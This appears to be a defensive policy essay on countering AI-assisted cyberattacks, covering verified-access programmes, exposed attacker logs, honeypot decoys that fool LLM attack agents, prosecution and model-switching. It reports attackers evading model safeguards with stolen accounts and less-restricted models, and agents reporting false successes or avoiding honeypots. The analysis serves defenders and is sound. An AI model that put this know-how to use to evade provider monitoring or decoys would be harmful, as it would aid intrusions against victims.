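Security professionals break into systems with permission, so their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. OALABS remarks that sometimes the only difference between an authorised test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find weaknesses in code, which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Identity checks are meant to tell these users apart by examining the person instead of the request.

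Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The second tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and it allows up to 75 users. The third is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

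OpenAI has a similar programme, now called Daybreak. It began as a pilot in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that it would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals can now get only the lower level, Daybreak Blue, while approved organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which includes models built for offensive security work. Individuals must prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The identity check includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

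The most capable models come with further conditions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the November model had stricter identity and account-security requirements, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk work.

Neither company has shown that these checks reduce attacks, and showing it would be hard because nobody knows what the excluded people would have done with access. But a good argument for the checks is that if most legitimate testers verify themselves, a provider can block more of the remaining suspicious requests with less risk of blocking defenders. This works only if defenders enrol quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on individual applications within two days and on offensive-testing teams within two weeks, but says high demand is currently slowing the team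 reviews.

Verified users also have to accept more scrutiny. Anthropic generally requires them to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards, even if members had opted out of sharing. Some members feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of model training and that the data was for preventing abuse. A programme like this depends on defenders volunteering to be monitored, so a dispute over how the company uses their work can weaken it.

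### Traces that operators leave behind

An operator who wants to stay hidden has to read text before publishing it and keep the records of the work private. Investigators can search for lapses in either task. Leftover model text on CopyCop's sites exposed its editorial instructions, which were useful well beyond the articles that contained them.

One instruction in the checklist was to leave out any mention of other media. Icard and colleagues found that quoted sentences made up 11% of the average CopyCop article, compared with 32% in the ordinary French press. The checklist came from a single article, so it can't prove that the whole network followed the same rules. But it gave the researchers a specific prediction, and the rest of the collection was consistent with it.

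The researchers also tried to identify the model by having seven models rewrite the articles and comparing how much each one changed them. AI systems tend to change AI-written text less than human-written text. The results support an earlier attribution to Meta's Llama 3 family and suggest that Mistral models were also used. This helped investigators understand the operation. But if the operators ran open-weight models on their own machines, no provider had an account to close, so investigators had no easy way to stop them.

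Investigators can learn much more from exposed logs. In the OALABS case, the owner of the server the attacker was using discovered the intrusion and copied the attacker's whole working folder before cleaning up. The session logs recorded the February 2026 theft of the web developer's Claude installation, because the attacker had used Claude to carry it out.

The attacker had also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. Help Net Security reports that the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. The internet address victims find after an ordinary break-in may belong to another victim, but this attacker had used the same assistant for his crimes and his job applications, so a single folder linked the two.

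Investigators find exposed logs late; the 14 break-ins that OALABS documented had already happened. Investigators also can't choose when an operator will leave logs exposed, and careful operators may never do so. Exposed logs are therefore much better for warning victims and understanding methods than for preventing a particular attack.

### Faults in unchecked code

A program with an unnoticed fault can fail in ways that help its targets. Gmail only had to apply the standard sender check it already applied to everyone. The bulk mailer's messages failed that check because of a fault, which he had to find and repair to reach more people.

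Faults in ransomware are more complicated because the victim suffers first. Halcyon's discovery that Sicarii throws away its decryption key came too late to save anybody's files, but it changed whether victims should pay. Suppose a company would pay up to $1 million to recover its files, and the gang demands $300,000. If the company thinks payment has an 80% chance of working, the expected benefit is $800,000 and paying looks worthwhile. Once it learns that the files can't be recovered, it has no reason to pay for decryption, though it may still consider paying to stop the gang publishing stolen data.

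Defenders risk little by publishing a fault like this one. A gang that reads about it may repair its program, but a working decryptor would at least let future victims get their files back. Publishing is riskier when the fault helps victims, for instance by letting them recover files without paying. Investigators then have to weigh the victims who would hear about the fault against those who would lose its benefit if the gang repaired it.

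It would be a mistake for defenders to count on bad code for protection. The evidence consists of individual cases, which don't show how often faults protect anyone. VECT's fault destroyed the files that companies most needed, so its victims would have been better off if the code had worked properly. Faulty output can also waste defenders' time, since somebody has to examine AI-generated attack code to find out that it doesn't work.

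### Decoys and false data

Suppose a gardening club's secretary adds an invented member to the membership list, with an email address that nobody else knows. No real member has any reason to write to it. If an advertisement arrives there, she knows somebody has copied the list.

Security teams plant fake passwords, files and entire computers, called honeypots, which raise an alarm when an intruder uses them. These decoys can also mislead an AI agent. An agent that breaks into a convincing copy of a website gets the same sign of success as one that breaks into the real site. Attackers can normally check easily whether a break-in worked, but a good decoy makes that check unreliable.

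*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on deliberately vulnerable web applications. An AI model planned decoys for each application in advance, and once a visitor's behaviour identified it as an attacker, the system sent its later requests to an isolated copy. The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that the researchers ran with a DeepSeek model. ARTEX was released in July 2026, and real intruders were using it by late August.

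| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of the 40 runs behind the first zero were valid, so the true rate could be as high as 11%. For the 20 new tasks, it could be nearly 17%. The defence probably looks better in the first row than it really is, because the researchers developed it using those tasks and that attacker. The last row is the fairest test, because the researchers didn't use its tasks to design the defence.

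ARTEX still found working attacks, but the decoys mostly diverted them to harmless targets. On the 20 new tasks, it broke into 12 of the decoy copies, compared with 15 of the real sites when there was no defence.

An operator would have learned little of this from ARTEX's reports. Across 120 tasks, some of them against a second version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In 20 of those cases it had not broken into anything, and the false result came from the bait alone. It expressed doubt about the planted secret in only seven other runs. In five reports it correctly labelled one item as a decoy but presented another planted item as real, although the researchers had told the agents to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

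Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Roh and colleagues don't attribute this result to the model, because the two attackers worked under different instructions and recorded their findings differently. Even so, stronger models could plausibly be harder to fool.

*AgentSnare* (2026) reports an even higher rate of false success. Agents in its tests tried to declare their task complete 724 times, and 648 of those attempts (89.5%) relied on evidence from decoys. The figure was 28.9% for Cowrie, an older honeypot. In AgentTrap, a third system that Roh and colleagues describe, decoys reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both AgentTrap and AgentSnare left the real weakness within reach, but AgentSnare reported no real break-ins, so the quality of the decoys evidently matters a great deal.

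A small experiment casts doubt on whether decoys prevent anything that ordinary repairs wouldn't. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let a small open-weight model attack a mock database that was leaking a real key. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of 20 after he closed it. It also failed in every session when he closed the leak and put a fake key in its place, so the decoy prevented no additional thefts. The decoy did identify the attacker and trigger a cut-off in 19 of those 20 sessions, which closing the leak alone could not do. In an earlier trial, another model ignored decoys placed beside a real weakness and used the weakness instead.

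The two studies are compatible because Ghifiardi knew about the leak and could close it, while Roh and colleagues gave their defender no description of the weakness, so the defender could not fix it. Repairing a known weakness is better than using decoys, which are most useful when the owner hasn't found the weakness or hasn't had time to fix it. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that simply blocked the attackers it identified, which might have protected the real sites equally well without deceiving anybody.

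Planning decoys took a median of a little over $2 and between 7 and 16 minutes per application. That is about half what the shopping hacker spent attacking each site, though it leaves out the cost of running an isolated copy. Mistakes may be a bigger problem than cost. A simulated ordinary visitor was never treated as an attacker in 117 runs, but it only followed links, and a real system would have to recognise attackers among customers who log in, search and upload files. Ghifiardi also found that a legitimate AI agent, which had been given the correct key, chose the fake one and lost its access, so the old assumption that honest users never touch a decoy is less safe when some of those users are agents.

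Attackers will also adapt. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them. Even this could help defenders a little if agents start to mistake real systems for honeypots and avoid them too.

### Arresting and prosecuting the person

Whoever runs an attack has to remain unidentified or live somewhere the police won't act, and has to turn the results into money without being traced. Police can arrest suspects and seize equipment. Governments can also sanction people, including those they can't arrest, by freezing their assets and forbidding companies to deal with them.

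Japan's Rakuten Mobile prosecutions show that a criminal case may reveal little about the role of AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* dates the attack on the phone company to February 2025 and attributes it to teenagers using a program made with generative AI, but grades the AI use only as "suspected". It gives the same grade to a similar entry from the month before, about a teenager and the company Kaikatsu Frontier. Prosecutors don't need to establish who or what wrote the program, which is the most important question here, because a court can decide whether somebody broke into a system without knowing the answer.

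A few cases can't show whether prosecution deters other people. The Indian influencers and marketers whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed offer better evidence, because the threat of arrest seemed to influence them. That threat matters much less to a troll group that can discard its accounts.

The threat of arrest means little to GTG-1002 if, as Anthropic concluded, a state was behind the group. Arrests can also target the wrong people. A scam syndicate can replace the trafficked workers who chat with its victims. Arresting the specialists who handle the final stage, or the people who launder the money, would harm the syndicate far more.

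The OALABS case shows that identifying a suspect is far from enough to secure an arrest. Investigators had a CV and a home address available online, which is more than most victims get. But police in one country still have to take an interest in break-ins at companies that may be in several others.

### How much extra checking is enough

Several of these measures work partly by giving the operator more to check. In the earlier invented example, half the drafts were usable and each accepted message took 4 minutes, compared with 10 by hand. If defenders could double the review time from 2 to 4 minutes per draft, each accepted message would take 8 minutes. The operator would lose two thirds of the time saved but still have a reason to use AI.

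The saving would disappear if review took 5 minutes, or if it took 4 minutes and the usable share fell to 40%. Defenders would probably find it easier to change both review time and the usable share a little than to change either one enough on its own.

Convincing false results can slow an operator more than longer reviews do. When the reviewer in that example missed a tenth of the bad outputs and lost an hour to each one missed, a good output took 10 minutes. Doubling the review time raises that to 14 minutes, but tripling the share of bad outputs missed, with the same review time, raises it to 22.

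Some decoys hurt a criminal more than others. A fake password wastes a few seconds, whereas a fake customer database could lose a criminal a buyer's trust. The shopping campaign shows how little decoys might add to attackers' costs when mistakes do them little harm. Suppose its agents had broken into 100 real sites and 100 decoys for the same $5,000, and the hacker had paid someone $30 an hour to inspect each for ten minutes. Each real break-in would have cost $60, compared with $55 with the same inspection but no decoys. The extra $5 would not have discouraged anyone, so the decoys would have been useful only if they raised the alarm or protected the real sites.

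### Moving to another model or account

An operator whom one provider blocks can try another. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an AI-generated summary of what is evidently the Unit 42 case, reports that the attacker chose DeepSeek because the safety controls of Western models blocked offensive work. This is good evidence that blocking leads operators to switch models. But a better model might have met the same obstacles that stopped this agent, so the case gives little support to the idea that the switch protects anyone.

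The operator with 12 agents offers slightly better evidence, since commercial models refused and left the attacks to weaker ones, and the agents made up results. If a change of model cuts the usable share of outputs from 50% to 25%, each accepted output takes 8 minutes of review instead of 4, as if reviewing each output took twice as long. A weaker model may also be easier to fool with decoys. If so, blocking by providers and the target's decoys would reinforce each other.

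Blocking could have the opposite effect on propaganda, because some open-weight models complied readily in the test by Quelle and colleagues. Blocking therefore matters most for difficult technical work, and only as long as open-weight models remain clearly worse at it.

Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, which run only on a provider's service. This overstates attackers' preference for closed models, because the logs came from tools that are usually connected to such models. But it does show that many operators were still using models whose providers could see their activity.

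Some operators used stolen accounts. The OALABS attacker kept several more stolen copies of Claude in compressed folders, and *AI Hacking Incidents* lists at least three confirmed cases of stolen access to AI services between May 2024 and February 2025. Closing a stolen account punishes its owner and does very little to an attacker who has spares. Musser's estimate of what a closed account costs the operator is therefore probably too high for operators who steal accounts in batches.

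Identity checks don't solve this on their own, because a thief who takes over a verified account inherits its owner's reputation. Physical security keys help because copying someone's files doesn't copy the key. Anthropic also requires organisations in its programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme's first tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. But these rules apply only to those who enrol, and the developer whose Claude was stolen designed websites and had no reason to enrol.

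A stolen account's history is a drawback for the thief. If an account used for website design is suddenly used to break into companies, its activity changes more abruptly than that of a new account used for security work from the start. A provider that compares each user's current activity with their past activity could notice the change.

### When the person does less

An operator who sends one instruction and leaves gives the provider almost no human messages to judge, but every step the agent takes still goes through the model. The GTG-1002 operators made only a few decisions per target while the AI made thousands of requests, all of which Anthropic could see. A provider can therefore still watch for misuse when an agent does most of the work, provided that it monitors what the agent does as well as what the person asks. It can't do this when the model runs on the operator's own machine.

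Agents keep more records than people do, and operators who don't read an agent's reports are unlikely to secure its logs. In the Unit 42 case, the agent exposed the operator's files. Investigators will probably keep finding such material as long as operators delegate this much, but still by luck and usually after the attack.

Faults that produce an error message will become rarer, because AI agents can increasingly fix them without human help. The remaining faults will tend to produce no error message, such as a flaw in a decryption tool that nobody has tested on a large file.

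Decoys should gain more than other defences when attackers automate. A person who breaks into a hospital and finds a suspiciously tidy list of passwords may sense that something is wrong or ask a colleague, but an agent that tests its success only against the system it attacked has to rely on whatever that system returns. An operator can restore the human check, but this brings back labour that the agent was meant to save.

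The person at the end of the chain is harder to replace with automation, because somebody has to want the result and benefit from it. There may be fewer such people per crime. The scam division in Myanmar had about 300 staff, any of whom might escape and talk to investigators, while the operator with 12 agents had no colleagues who could expose the scheme. But arresting that operator would have removed the only person directing the agents, while arresting one worker would hardly have slowed the scam division.
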